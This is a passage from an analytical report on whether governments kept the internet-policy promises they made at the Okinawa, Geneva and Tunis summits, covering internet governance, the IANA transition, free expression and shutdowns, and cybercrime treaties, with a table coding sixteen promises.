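Governments kept the promise to create a forum, and here the declaration clearly mattered. Nobody else was preparing such a forum in 2005, and the working group that recommended it existed only because the Geneva summit had asked for one. The United Nations would probably have held occasional meetings on the internet anyway, but not a yearly one open to anybody. The forum's effect on the internet is much harder to find. A discussion forum can influence policy without any record of it, but after twenty meetings one would expect at least a few well-documented cases.

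### Enhanced cooperation after Tunis

The Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, began on time. In early 2006 he asked Nitin Desai, an Indian economist who had chaired the working group before Tunis, to consult governments and other organisations informally. Desai found that they did not agree on what they were supposed to start. In 2008 the UN asked roughly ten organisations, including ICANN and the ITU, to report on their progress. Those that replied mostly described work they were already doing.

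India made the most concrete proposal in October 2011, when it asked the General Assembly to create a Committee for Internet-Related Policies. The committee of 50 governments would develop policies and oversee the bodies that run the internet's technical systems. The United States and its allies opposed it, as did many companies and civil society groups, who feared that governments would use it to control what people could do online. The Assembly never adopted the plan.

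In December 2012 the Assembly tried a working group instead, under the Commission on Science and Technology for Development. The group had 42 members: 22 governments, and five members each from business, civil society, the technical and academic community, and international organisations. It sent out a questionnaire, met from 2013 to 2014 and could not agree on recommendations. At the ten-year review in 2015, governments asked for a second group, which met under a Brazilian chair from 2016 until January 2018 and also failed to agree on recommendations.

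Both times, members disagreed about what the Tunis promise required. Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and others thought it required a new place where governments could decide internet policy together. The United States, Japan and most European governments thought existing organisations were already carrying it out. Because the groups worked by consensus, either camp could block a result, but the camp content with existing arrangements lost nothing when the talks failed.

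Enhanced cooperation has arguably taken place without being called that. Governments now discuss the internet in many more organisations than they did in 2005, and since 2016 no government has authorised changes to the root zone. If the promise meant only better contact between existing bodies, governments have kept it. But they also wrote in paragraph 70 that the cooperation should include developing "globally-applicable principles" for managing the internet's critical resources, and they have never agreed on such principles through this process.

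The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution left the matter unchanged. It reaffirmed that internet governance should follow the Geneva and Tunis texts, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". The next paragraph recalled that the second working group had met to develop recommendations, but not that it had failed to agree on any. The resolution does not mention the first group.

During the negotiations, some governments asked for a governments-only segment of the IGF, which a few of them saw as an answer to the Tunis promise. Others feared this would make the forum less open. CADE reports that the compromise was a "dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". The experts who met in April 2026 suggested adapting existing sessions for ministers, so the dialogue may change little in practice.

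Neither side was satisfied. According to Digital Watch, Iran complained at the closing session that enhanced cooperation remained undefined and unimplemented, and that the resolution treated the forum as a substitute for it. The United States had serious reservations about any text that might legitimise international governance of the internet. Both joined the consensus anyway, as they had in Tunis.

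Governments partly implemented this promise, in the weakest sense. UN officials started the process and governments held the talks, but the governments did not produce the principles or agree on what an equal footing required. Without paragraph 69, they would very likely have had the same argument in other UN bodies, above all the ITU, where several were already pressing for a larger role.

### How American oversight ended

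The United States gave up its role on 1 October 2016, outside the enhanced cooperation process. The Commerce Department had announced on 14 March 2014 that it would let its contract with ICANN lapse once the internet's users and operators had agreed on a replacement. The replacement had to keep the naming system secure and stable, serve its customers and preserve an open internet. The department also ruled out any plan that handed its role to governments or an intergovernmental organisation.

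Working groups open to anyone spent two years on the plan, which ICANN submitted in March 2016. A new ICANN affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, would perform the IANA functions. ICANN's members, including companies, technical bodies and users' groups, gained the power to remove its board. No one now authorises changes to the root zone before ICANN and Verisign carry them out.

Congress had used spending bills to delay the transfer, and Senator Ted Cruz led a campaign against it, arguing that it would help authoritarian governments censor the internet. Four American states sued to stop it, and a federal judge in Texas denied their request hours before the contract expired.

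The result meets part of the demand that critics made at Tunis. Governments now have equal standing in the naming system because the United States gave up its special power rather than sharing it. They advise ICANN through a committee, and the board can reject their agreed advice if 60 per cent of its members vote to. ICANN remains a Californian organisation subject to American courts and sanctions. The second working group on enhanced cooperation held most of its meetings after the transfer and still failed, so the dispute was never only about the root zone.

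### Why the United States let go

American officials explained the transfer as the completion of the 1998 plan. That is accurate, and it explains why the role went to a private body, but not why the transfer happened when it did. The department had missed its own target by more than thirteen years, and in 2005 it had said it would keep the role.

The timing suggests that Edward Snowden's disclosures influenced the decision. Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), began in June 2013 to reveal how much of the world's communications the agency collected. In September Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, whose own communications the NSA had monitored, attacked the United States at the UN General Assembly and called for new international rules for the internet. In October the heads of ICANN and nine other technical organisations met in Montevideo and called for a faster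 end to the American role. Rousseff then agreed to host a world conference on internet governance in São Paulo in April 2014. The Commerce Department made its announcement nine months after the first disclosures and less than six weeks before the conference.

The disclosures mattered because American oversight rested on other countries' trust, and because the technical organisations, which had mostly defended the arrangement, now wanted it to end. The disclosures had no technical connection with the root zone, since authorising a change to a list of address endings does not help anyone read email. The department's contract was due to expire in September 2015, so officials would have had to review it soon anyway.

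WSIS also contributed by turning an obscure contract into a grievance that governments raised year after year, so in 2013 the United States had an existing demand to meet. The Montevideo statement repeats the Tunis phrase "on an equal footing", though its signatories applied it to all participants and not only to governments. The ban on an intergovernmental successor also suggests that the department had the same opponents in mind as in 2005. With another UN review of WSIS due in 2015, handing over to a private body was a way to remove their best argument.

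But nine months of scandal brought about the transfer that eight years of pressure after Tunis had not. The summit may even have delayed it. Other governments were preparing proposals to take over the Commerce Department's role when the department announced that it would keep it, and withdrawing under that threat would have been hard to defend in Congress. The transfer would probably have happened without WSIS, given the 1998 plan and the 2013 disclosures. Without Snowden it would probably have come several years later, if at all, because by 2017 there was a new administration and Congress had already tried to block the transfer.

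## Free expression and the free flow of information

Governments argued about what people could say online two years before they argued at Tunis about who controlled the internet's address system. They settled the earlier dispute by promising free expression in one paragraph of the Geneva Declaration and listing its limits in the next, which allowed China, Cuba and Tunisia to sign the same text as Switzerland and the United States.

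### What governments promised

The G8 leaders promised the least. Their Okinawa Charter lists the "free flow of information and knowledge" among the democratic values on which the information society depends. This is a belief about society and would not count as a commitment under the Toronto researchers' 2026 test. The phrase "free flow of information" also appears in the Charter's privacy clause, where the concern is that rules on personal data might hinder business.

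In paragraph 4 of the Geneva Declaration, the governments at the World Summit on the Information Society reaffirmed the right to freedom of opinion and expression "as an essential foundation of the Information Society". They took the wording of this right from Article 19 of the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which covers information sent "through any media and regardless of frontiers". In paragraph 55 they reaffirmed their commitment to freedom of the press and to independent and varied media. The Plan of Action added that governments should encourage laws guaranteeing the independence of the media. None of these promises has a deadline, a way to measure progress or anyone assigned to check it.

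### How the limits got into the text

In May 2003, China proposed amending an early draft to make free expression subject to restrictions for national security, public order, health and morals. It took these grounds from a UN treaty that it had signed but not ratified. It also wanted the draft to refer to Article 29 of the Universal Declaration, which says that people have duties to the community and that the law may limit their rights to protect other people's rights, morality, public order and the general welfare "in a democratic society".

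By July negotiators had put the whole text of WSIS's *Draft Declaration of Principles* (2003) in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. The talks stalled in September, and the paragraphs on the media were among the most contested. The Register's *World+dog fight over World Summit of The Information Society* (2003) reports that China wanted the Declaration to put national law first, while the United States wanted the free flow of information preserved in any clause that might justify restrictions. ITU's *Resumed session of PREPCOM 3 achieves considerable progress* (2003) reports that by mid-November delegations had agreed on three-quarters of the Declaration, but not on whether to tie Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to Article 29.

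Delegates reached a compromise on free expression late on the last Saturday before the summit. *Summit delegates clear free speech hurdle* (Landon and Nelson) describes the United States, the European Union and Switzerland on one side and China, Egypt, Vietnam and Cuba on the other. Comparing the adopted text with the 5 November draft (WSIS, 2003) shows what each side won.

| Subject | Draft of 5 November | Adopted text | Who gained |
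|---|---|---|---|
| National laws | The Declaration overrides no national law (in brackets) | It overrides no national law "adopted in furtherance of" the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration and other international agreements | Supporters of free expression |
| Media | Media operate "in accordance with the legal system of each country" (in brackets) | National law is mentioned only for diversity of ownership | Supporters of free expression |
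| Article 29 | Commitment to its "relevant provisions" | Commitment to its provisions, and a new sentence against using rights "contrary to the purposes and principles of the United Nations" | Supporters of national law |
| Standards in journalism | Media professionals set them (in brackets) | Governments call for "responsible use and treatment of information by the media" | Supporters of national law |

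The supporters of national law lost their strongest clause. Under the November wording, a government with a law against insulting the president could have answered any complaint by citing that law. Under the adopted wording, it would have to argue that the law furthers the Universal Declaration. China also failed to get national security into the list of limits, because Article 29 does not mention it. But no body decides whether a law furthers the Universal Declaration, so each government judges its own laws and can cite "public order" under Article 29.

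Marc Furrer, who represented Switzerland, said that countries with free media "can live with" the result. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a professor of communication policy, had described the task as finding language "which saves face for both sides". Delegations later had much the same argument over the UN cybercrime convention, which human rights groups objected to.

### What happened at Tunis

Tunisia had proposed the summit. When Geneva also offered to host it, the ITU's secretary general split it in two, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Night in Tunisia* (2005). President Zine El-Abidine Ben Ali, who had ruled Tunisia since 1987, hoped the event would improve his reputation.

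On 11 November 2005, five days before the summit opened, attackers beat and stabbed the French journalist Christophe Boltanski in a heavily policed part of central Tunis. His newspaper had published his article on Tunisia's human rights record the day before. Robert Ménard, the head of Reporters Without Borders, had a visa and accreditation, but officials turned him back at the airport.

Many Tunisian human rights groups could not attend the official event because the state refused them legal status. Human Rights Watch (2005) reported that they and foreign organisations planned a "Citizens' Summit" and rented rooms in a large hotel, but lost the venue. When they tried to meet at the German cultural centre on 14 November, police shoved and threatened them and the journalists present. A coalition of 14 free-expression groups then withdrew from the official event (Newswatch, *Free expression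 groups pull out of WSIS event*, 2005).

At the opening of the Tunis summit on 16 November, Switzerland's president, Samuel Schmid, said it was "not acceptable" for the UN to keep as members states that imprison people only for criticising their government online or in the press. He also said he expected that anyone in Tunis could speak freely, inside and outside the summit (Schmid, 2005, *Statement from the Swiss Confederation*). Tunisian television, broadcasting with a slight delay, cut away from the speech to a commentator.

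The authorities were also censoring the internet. Human Rights Watch had just published a report on online censorship in the region. In Tunis, its press releases in French and Arabic, the languages most Tunisians read, led to a fake browser error page, while the English, German and Farsi versions opened normally. During the conference the government also blocked the Swiss news site Swissinfo.

The activists had one clear success when their press conference to announce the cancellation of the Citizens' Summit became a major human rights event (EDRi, *Tunisian government blocks citizens counter summit*, 2005). About 200 people came, including diplomats and the Iranian Nobel laureate Shirin Ebadi. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan sent a message of concern for eight Tunisians on hunger strike for freedom of expression and association. The strikers would probably not have had such an audience without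 the official summit. But CPJ thought the summit might have made conditions worse for local journalists, at least for a time.

On 18 November, all the governments present, including Tunisia's, reaffirmed the freedom to seek, receive and impart information in paragraph 42 of the Tunis Agenda. A week after the summit opened, Switzerland summoned the Tunisian ambassador and told the head of its delegation to protest to the ITU, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sends formal complaint to Tunisia* (2005). But the Swiss Federal Office of Communications later concluded that Tunisia had "clearly failed" to signal any improvement in human rights. Ben Ali stayed in power until an uprising in January 2011.

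### Shutdowns

The digital rights organisation Access Now defines an internet shutdown as a deliberate disruption that makes the internet or other electronic communications unusable for particular people or places. Its count includes nationwide blackouts, blocks on single platforms and wartime attacks on networks. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the latest edition, lists at least 313 shutdowns in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The 2025 shutdowns took place in 52 countries, compared with 28 in 2016 (The Wire).

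Myanmar (95 shutdowns) and India (65) accounted for just over half of the 2025 total. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns, followed by protests, with 64. Authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns during protests.

These figures are a minimum, since Rosson and Anthonio rely on technical measurements, news reports and personal accounts, and they revise earlier years as evidence arrives. Better detection probably explains some of the growth. The coalition that collects the reports was founded by about 70 organisations in 2016 and now has more than 366. The count began thirteen years after the Geneva summit, so it can't show whether governments behaved differently before they signed.

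The count also doesn't measure severity well. A cut in one district counts the same as a national blackout, and a government that filters the internet every day has little need to switch it off. China, for example, appears only twice in the 2025 list.

### A longer-running index

Freedom House, an American non-profit, scores countries out of 100 on internet freedom in its yearly *Freedom on the Net*. In the 2026 edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive yearly decline in internet freedom. China, Myanmar and Iran are among the least free countries, and Estonia is the freest. Scores fell in 16 of the 38 countries assessed and rose in 8, according to VPNLab.io's *Freedom on the Net 2026*.

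The set of countries assessed in Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net* changes between editions, which makes some of its headline figures hard to interpret. The 2025 edition (Freedom House, 2025) covered 72 countries. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, report that only 9.1 per cent of the world's internet users live in countries rated "free", but this share leaves out people in free countries that Freedom House did not assess.

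The sixteen declines go back only to 2011. Freedom House's older index, *Freedom in the World*, which covers political rights and civil liberties in general, is a better guide to the years around the summits. It has fallen for twenty consecutive years, starting at about the time of the Tunis summit. Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (2026) shows that media freedom and personal expression are among the freedoms that deteriorated most over those two decades. The summit did not cause this decline, but its supporters have no general improvement to credit to it.

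### Whether signing changed behaviour

The United States, the EU and Switzerland, on one side of the Geneva negotiations, mostly protected free speech already, while China, Egypt, Vietnam and Cuba, on the other, did not. As a rough test, if signing had mattered, the second group should have become more like the first in protecting speech.

Freedom House still rated all four countries "Not Free", its lowest category, in 2025. Some members of the first group have slipped, though from a much higher level. Half of the 18 countries rated free for internet freedom lost points in the 2025 edition, including Germany and the United States, which each lost three (Freedom House). On Freedom House's broader index, the United States has lost 12 points in two decades, and its score of 81 out of 100 is its lowest since that scale began in 2002.

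The shutdown count would be misleading here. For 2025, it lists three shutdowns in the first group (one each in the United States, Latvia and Lithuania) and three in the second (two in China and one in Vietnam). The groups look equal only because the second relies on other methods.

It is hard to find a restriction that any of the four governments in the second group lifted because of the Declaration, though they might have censored even more without it. Where freedom has clearly improved, the usual reason is a new government. Vesteinsson found strong gains after the fall of repressive leaders, including in Bangladesh, where the authorities have since moved to outlaw shutdowns.

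### Something to cite

Supporters can answer that a declaration works slowly, by supplying language that others later use. ICT4Peace's *Navigating the Digital Frontier* credits the Geneva text with adapting human rights principles to the digital environment. Article 19 had covered "any media" since 1948, so this was a smaller change than it sounds, but the wording has lasted. At an ITU treaty conference in 2012, a speaker reminded delegates that the summit had affirmed the free flow of information (ITU). The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution reaffirmed Article 19 in paragraph 73 and Article 29, with its limits on rights, in paragraph 75. It also added promises that the Geneva text lacks, including that people's offline rights "must also be protected online".

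In October 2025 ARTICLE 19 (2025), a free-expression organisation named after the article, asked negotiators to defend the draft paragraphs that anchored the summit's results in international human rights law. The final resolution also anchors them there, but because the draft already did, the campaigners at most prevented governments from removing this language. It had a negligible effect on the conduct of at least one government. Iran joined the consensus on 17 December, and the following January its authorities answered mass protests with a near-total internet shutdown that lasted 20 days.

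Courts have had more effect. In 2025 the court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS ruled that Senegal had broken the law by shutting down the internet. Senegal is not on that year's list of shutdowns, but its voters had already replaced the government in 2024. The same court ruled against Togo in 2020, yet Togo is on the 2025 list. The court applies the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a binding treaty that protects expression independently of the Geneva Declaration.

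Condemnation without a court ruling has achieved less. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights condemned Tanzania's five-day blackout during the October 2025 elections, according to Access Now. Uganda's government cut internet access during its own election the following January.

### The verdict

Some signatories kept the promise of free expression, but these were mostly governments that already protected speech, and several now protect it less well than they did. The governments that would have had to change their behaviour ignored the promise. The record would probably look much the same without the Declaration, since UN texts already contained both the right and its limits.

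The promise not to tax downloads was easier to enforce than the promise of free expression, because taxing downloads harms foreign companies, whose governments can retaliate. A government that silences its critics harms its own citizens, who were not parties to the promise, and does little harm to other governments. It also controls the police, and usually the broadcasters and courts, so it can silence the people best placed to expose a breach. Switzerland could summon an ambassador, but it could not make Tunisian television broadcast the Swiss president's speech.

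Pressure on a government that shuts down the internet has to come from bodies it does not control. In 2025 the International Criminal Court formally recognised a link between internet shutdowns and crimes against humanity, which could eventually put some officials at risk of prosecution. Neither Myanmar nor India, the two countries with the most shutdowns that year, is a member of the court.

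## Cybercrime: from summit text to treaty

Part of what governments promised about computer crime is now binding law in 82 countries. In paragraph 8 of the Okinawa Charter, the G8 leaders called for coordinated action to create a "crime-free and secure cyberspace". Their one specific promise was to strengthen cooperation in the Lyon Group, a committee of senior police, justice and foreign ministry officials that the G8 had formed in the mid-1990s to fight organised crime. They also promised to keep talking to industry about hacking, viruses and the protection of vital networks, but they set no deadline for any of these commitments.

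The security section of the 2003 Geneva Plan of Action was no more exact. It said that governments should work with companies to prevent and detect cybercrime, consider laws that would let police investigate it, and promote mutual assistance. By the time governments met in Tunis, a treaty already did most of this, and the Tunis Agenda cited it as an example.

### What the Budapest Convention requires

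The treaty is the Convention on Cybercrime. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001, and it took effect on 1 July 2004.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) lists nine kinds of conduct that countries joining the convention must make criminal. Five are attacks on computers and data, such as breaking into a system or intercepting its traffic. The others are computer-related forgery, computer-related fraud, child pornography and copyright offences. Countries must also allow their police to preserve, search and seize data and to intercept communications, with safeguards for human rights. These powers apply to any crime that leaves electronic evidence, such as a murder planned by email.

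The most practical duties concern speed. Suppose someone breaks into a French bank through a server in Japan. The Japanese internet provider may delete its connection records within hours or days, long before a formal request could arrive from Paris. The convention requires each party to run a contact point that answers day and night, so French police can call the Japanese one at once. Japan must then have the provider's records preserved for at least 60 days while France prepares its formal request. It can refuse only on narrow grounds, such as considering the offence political. If the records show that the intruder came through a third country, Japan must quickly tell France which provider carried the connection, so France can repeat the process there.

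Article 32 also lets police obtain data stored abroad without asking the other government if the data are public or if someone with the legal right to disclose them agrees. This provision later became Russia's main stated objection to the convention.

### How membership grew

The dates below come from the Council of Europe's *Milestones*. They also cover Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire and Papua New Guinea, which *Milestones* leaves out of its list of new members.

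| Period | Countries joining | Total parties |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2005 | 11 | 11 |
| 2006 to 2010 | 19 | 30 |
| 2011 to 2015 | 17 | 47 |
| 2016 to 2021 | 19 | 66 |
| 2022 to May 2026 | 16 | 82 |

No G8 country was among the first 11 parties to the Convention on Cybercrime. The United States joined in 2006, the first party from outside the Council of Europe, and France, Germany and Italy had joined by 2010. The United Kingdom, Japan and Canada joined between 2011 and 2015, and Russia never signed. According to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), two more states have signed without ratifying and 13 have been invited to join.

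The convention has also influenced countries that have not joined. By December 2025, the Council of Europe counted 134 states whose criminal laws on computer offences were in line with the convention, up from 70 in 2013. The organisation trains officials in many of these countries and has an interest in a high count. Some governments would have updated their laws anyway, but lawmakers who can copy an existing text are likely to end up with similar laws.

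Newer obligations have spread more slowly. A second protocol, which sets out faster ways to get electronic evidence from abroad, opened for signature in May 2022. By June 2026, 52 states had signed it but only four had ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

### Whether Okinawa caused anything

The Council of Europe had started on the treaty long before the G8 leaders met. It had issued non-binding recommendations on computer crime in 1989 and 1995. In November 1996 its committee on crime concluded that "only a binding international instrument" would be effective enough, and a group of experts began drafting one in April 1997. They missed their first deadline, the end of 1999, and got another year. On 25 April 2000, three months before the Okinawa summit, they published the Council's *Draft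 Convention on Cyber-crime* (2000), which was the nineteenth draft.

The Charter added little to the G8's own work either. In December 1997 justice and interior ministers had agreed on ten principles and a ten-point plan, set out in the G8's *Meeting of Justice and Interior Ministers of The Eight* (1997). The plan's first point was for each country to name a contact who could be reached at any hour. In 1998 the leaders agreed to carry out the plan "rapidly". By October 1999, when the ministers met in Moscow, the contact network was running and had grown beyond the eight countries. The ministers then asked officials to organise a conference with industry, and the Charter praises one held in Paris. The ministers did not meet in 2000, the year of the Okinawa summit, according to the US Department of Justice. However, The Japan Times (2000) reported that the Lyon Group planned to meet in Japan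 that November, for the third time that year.

These earlier G8 texts, unlike the Charter, clearly influenced the treaty. The Council of Europe's explanatory report states that the compulsory contact points are based on the G8 network. The two exceptions in Article 32 also closely match principles that ministers adopted in Moscow, printed in an annex to the G8's *Ministerial Conference of the G-8 Countries on Combating Transnational Organized Crime* (1999). The ministers wrote that countries should implement these principles "through treaties", and the Council of Europe was then negotiating one. Five of the eight countries were members of the Council, and it had invited Canada, Japan and the United States to join the negotiations.

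The G8 and the Council may have influenced each other, since the Council's experts had been drafting for more than two years when the ministers met in Moscow. The contact network, however, came from the G8. Without it, the drafters might still have thought of contact points, but they would have had no working example to show hesitant governments.

The G8 acted on the promise it made at Okinawa. Its high-tech crime experts kept working, their network had 40 members by 2004 (G8 (2004)), and the group still exists under the G7 as an observer on the convention's committee. All of this would probably have happened without the Charter. Nobody has come close to the "crime-free" cyberspace that the eight governments promised. Alexander Seger, who used to run the secretariat of the convention's committee, argues in Just Security that Russia, one of the eight, is the largest single source of cybercrime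 and that its security services work with criminal groups.

### Russia's campaign for a UN treaty

Russia took part in drafting the Budapest Convention but refused to sign it. From 2004 its foreign ministry argued that Article 32 threatened national sovereignty, although Russia had chaired the 1999 meeting that adopted the same rule. Seger believes the real reasons were that Russia wanted governments to control the information reaching their citizens, which most parties did not accept, and that it had little interest in cooperating against cybercrime.

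Other governments had a better reason to want a new treaty. Countries that had not helped negotiate the Budapest Convention, such as India and Nigeria, could join only if every existing party agreed to invite them. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, also notes that many developing countries bear heavy costs from cybercrime and have little capacity to deal with it.

Russia pressed for a UN treaty at a crime congress in Brazil in 2010 but got an expert group instead. The group met seven times over a decade without agreeing that a treaty was needed. Russia then went to the General Assembly, which set up a negotiating committee in December 2019 at the request of Russia and 17 co-sponsors, including China, Iran and North Korea (The Cipher Brief). Talks began in early 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

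Russia wanted the treaty to cover "extremism" and incitement to subversion, but the final text includes neither. Democratic governments, most of them parties to the Budapest Convention, joined the talks and pushed for a narrower treaty. Negotiators copied the main offences, investigative powers and rules on cooperation from that convention. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024. Like the Budapest Convention, it includes a 24-hour contact network.

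Seger also writes that the UN talks caused a surge of interest in the Budapest Convention, but countries have joined only slightly faster. About three a year joined between 2016 and 2021, and about four a year have joined since 2022, similar to the rate between 2006 and 2010.

### Signatures and ratifications

Seventy-two states signed the treaty at a ceremony in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Shortly afterwards the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, predicted that it "should not take long" to reach the 40 ratifications needed for the treaty to enter into force. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports 96 signatures and three ratifications as of 4 December 2026. Germany, Canada, India and Indonesia were among the later signatories. The United States has not signed.

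Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the UN treaty, all between February and April 2026. Ratification is usually slow, because parliaments often have to change national law first. The Budapest Convention needed only five ratifications and still took more than two and a half years to come into force. Russia's government plans to send the UN treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*.

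The first three parties to the treaty have all made reservations, which are statements exempting a state from parts of a treaty. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records that all three rejected the clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also exempted itself from the articles on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, saying that they conflict with Islamic law and its national law and values. Vietnam declared that it would apply the treaty in line with its own constitution and laws. A binding treaty can therefore leave a government much of the freedom it had under a declaration.

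### The human rights dispute

Human rights groups mainly object that the treaty gives police wide powers and leaves many of the limits on those powers to each country's own law. Governments must help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A state where insulting the president carries a five-year prison sentence could use the treaty to request a critic's emails. Governments must also be able to intercept internet traffic in real time. Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile, compares this to Russia's "Yarovaya law", which makes telecom companies store everyone's messages for six months.

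Defenders of the treaty reply that it requires only the ability to act on individual requests, not such mass storage, and that parties to the Budapest Convention already have a similar duty. A government can also refuse a request that it believes is political. Seger adds that Iran, with Russia's support, tried and failed to have the human rights safeguards voted out. His praise for these safeguards is somewhat more credible because he worked for the rival convention, but he also warns that Russia could use the treaty to pursue dissidents and pressure foreign technology companies.

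The right to refuse protects a critic whose emails are in Sweden, if Swedish officials examine the request properly, but not one whose emails are in a country that also jails critics and is willing to cooperate. Two such governments can already help each other without a treaty, so the treaty mainly adds the danger that requests become more routine and look more legitimate. It is not yet in force, so there are no cases to test this.

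Governments now disagree about what to add to the treaty. To get it adopted, they agreed to negotiate a supplementary protocol on further crimes, which they will meet to discuss in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that Russia has again proposed offences involving extremism and "historical content", and a clause covering other harmful acts committed online. China wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information using AI. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway and New Zealand want governments to show first that existing laws leave a gap. Governments have also failed to agree on what part civil society groups may play in the meetings that will oversee the treaty.

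### Why this promise became law

Governments sometimes turn non-binding texts, often called "soft law", into treaties or statutes, as some legislatures have begun to do with AI companies' safety pledges. The Council of Europe took twelve years to get from its first recommendation on cybercrime to a treaty. The officials involved had found that recommendations brought national laws closer together but could not require one country's police to preserve evidence for another's.

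Interior and justice ministries wanted the change because it gave them new powers at home and help from abroad, whereas a promise of free expression limits what they can do. They also needed their foreign counterparts, since a country that never answered requests for help could hardly expect answers to its own. Governments have kept later promises in this field fairly well too. The G7 Research Group reports average compliance of 84 per cent on cybersecurity, against 75 per cent for all subjects, but it had graded only two of the 30 cybersecurity commitments.

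The treaty needed people to write it as well as governments that wanted it. The G8's experts had been meeting since 1996, and the Council of Europe's committee had a deadline and instructions to produce "a binding legal instrument". Governments never gave anyone a comparable task for "enhanced cooperation" on the internet. The treaty also needed only five ratifications to take effect, so Russia could stay out but could not block the others in the way Brazil and Turkey later blocked the renewal of the customs ban.

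The drafters also asked for things that many police forces were already doing. The G8's voluntary contact network had 40 members when the Budapest Convention came into force in July 2004 and made contact points compulsory for its parties.

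## Which promises were kept, and why

The governments at Geneva promised to respect free expression and to help one another fight cybercrime. Many went on to cooperate against cybercrime, but few of those that were censoring their citizens stopped. The sixteen promises below, taken from all seven cases, show whether such differences follow a pattern.

### The coding rule

A statement is in the table if the signatories undertook to do something themselves, instructed an official to do it, or endorsed a plan that set the task. The rule accepts weak verbs such as "should", because most texts from Geneva and Tunis use nothing stronger. It leaves out statements that only "welcome" something, and so excludes the Digital Solidarity Fund, the best-known failure of the period. Each promise belongs to one of five classes, according to what it asked for:

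- Body: set up a body or hold a meeting
- Continue: keep doing what signatories already do
- Outcome: reach a measurable outcome by a date
- Money: pay new money
- Control: give up control or tolerate opposition

Each verdict covers the period up to the deadline, or up to December 2026 if there was none. If some signatories were already complying before they signed, the verdict depends on the others. The last column gives a judgement on whether the result would have been different without the text. An asterisk marks a doubtful coding.

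| Promise | Class | Verdict | How long it held | Did the text cause the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create the DOT Force and have it report before Genoa (Okinawa, 2000) | Body | Implemented | 2000 to 2002 | Yes, about a year sooner |
| Settle the structure of an expert network by January 2002 (Genoa, 2001) | Body | Partly* | Launched December 2003; little trace after 2004 | Yes |
| Review existing sources of finance by the end of 2004 (Geneva, 2003) | Body | Implemented | Done once | Yes |
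| Convene a forum on internet governance (Tunis, 2005) | Body | Implemented | 2006 to now | Yes |
| Start a process towards "enhanced cooperation" by March 2006 (Tunis, 2005) | Body | Implemented* | 2006 to 2018 | Yes, though similar talks were likely elsewhere |
| Charge no customs duties on downloads until the next WTO conference (Okinawa, 2000) | Continue | Implemented | To the conference and beyond | No |
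| Charge no such duties, renewed at each conference (WTO, from 2001) | Continue | Reversed* | 2001 to 2026, with one gap | Probably not |
| Cooperate on computer crime through the Lyon Group (Okinawa, 2000) | Continue | Implemented | 2000 to now | No |
| Promote mutual assistance against cybercrime (Geneva, 2003) | Continue | Partly* | 2003 to now | No |
| Put ICTs within reach of over half of humanity by 2015 (Geneva, 2003) | Outcome | Implemented* | Since about 2008 | No |
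| Connect schools by 2015 (Geneva, 2003) | Outcome | Partly | Incomplete at the deadline | Probably not |
| Connect hospitals and health centres by 2015 (Geneva, 2003) | Outcome | Partly | Incomplete at the deadline | Probably not |
| Work to get developing countries financial and technical help (Okinawa, 2000) | Money | Partly* | A few grants, around 2002 | In part |
| Increase efforts to fund ICT in poorer countries (Geneva, 2003) | Money | Ignored | Never | No result |
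| Respect free expression and press freedom (Geneva, 2003) | Control | Ignored* | Never, where it required change | No result |
| Give all governments an equal footing and agree principles (Tunis, 2005) | Control | Ignored* | Never | No result |

Half of the codings are doubtful. The expert network came from the DOT Force's plan, which the G8 leaders only endorsed. Enhanced cooperation has two rows, one for starting the talks and one for their purpose. If it were coded as a single promise, it would be partly implemented. WTO members kept each renewal of the customs ban for its full term, so one could call the whole series implemented. Channels Television (2026) noted that the ban's expiry did not itself trigger any duties.

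The promise to cooperate against cybercrime fits the "continue" class imperfectly, because most of the governments at Geneva were not yet helping one another against it. The verdict on the promise to give half of humanity access to information and communication technologies depends on counting phones. Canada, France and Italy paid small sums after Okinawa, but the G8 as a group paid nothing. If the verdict on free expression covered all signatories, it would be "partly implemented".

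| Class | Promises | Implemented | Partly | Reversed | Ignored | Implemented, if doubtful codings change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 to 4 |
| Continue | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 to 3 |
| Outcome | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Money | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Control | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Governments kept seven of the sixteen promises. The text plausibly caused the result in four of them, all about bodies or meetings. The other three would have turned out much the same without the text.

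### Ability and cost

Governments could have kept most of these promises without help. Rich governments could have provided the money, and any government could have stopped jailing its critics. They mostly did neither, so inability does not explain the failures on funding and control. It does more to explain why schools in poorer countries remained unconnected.

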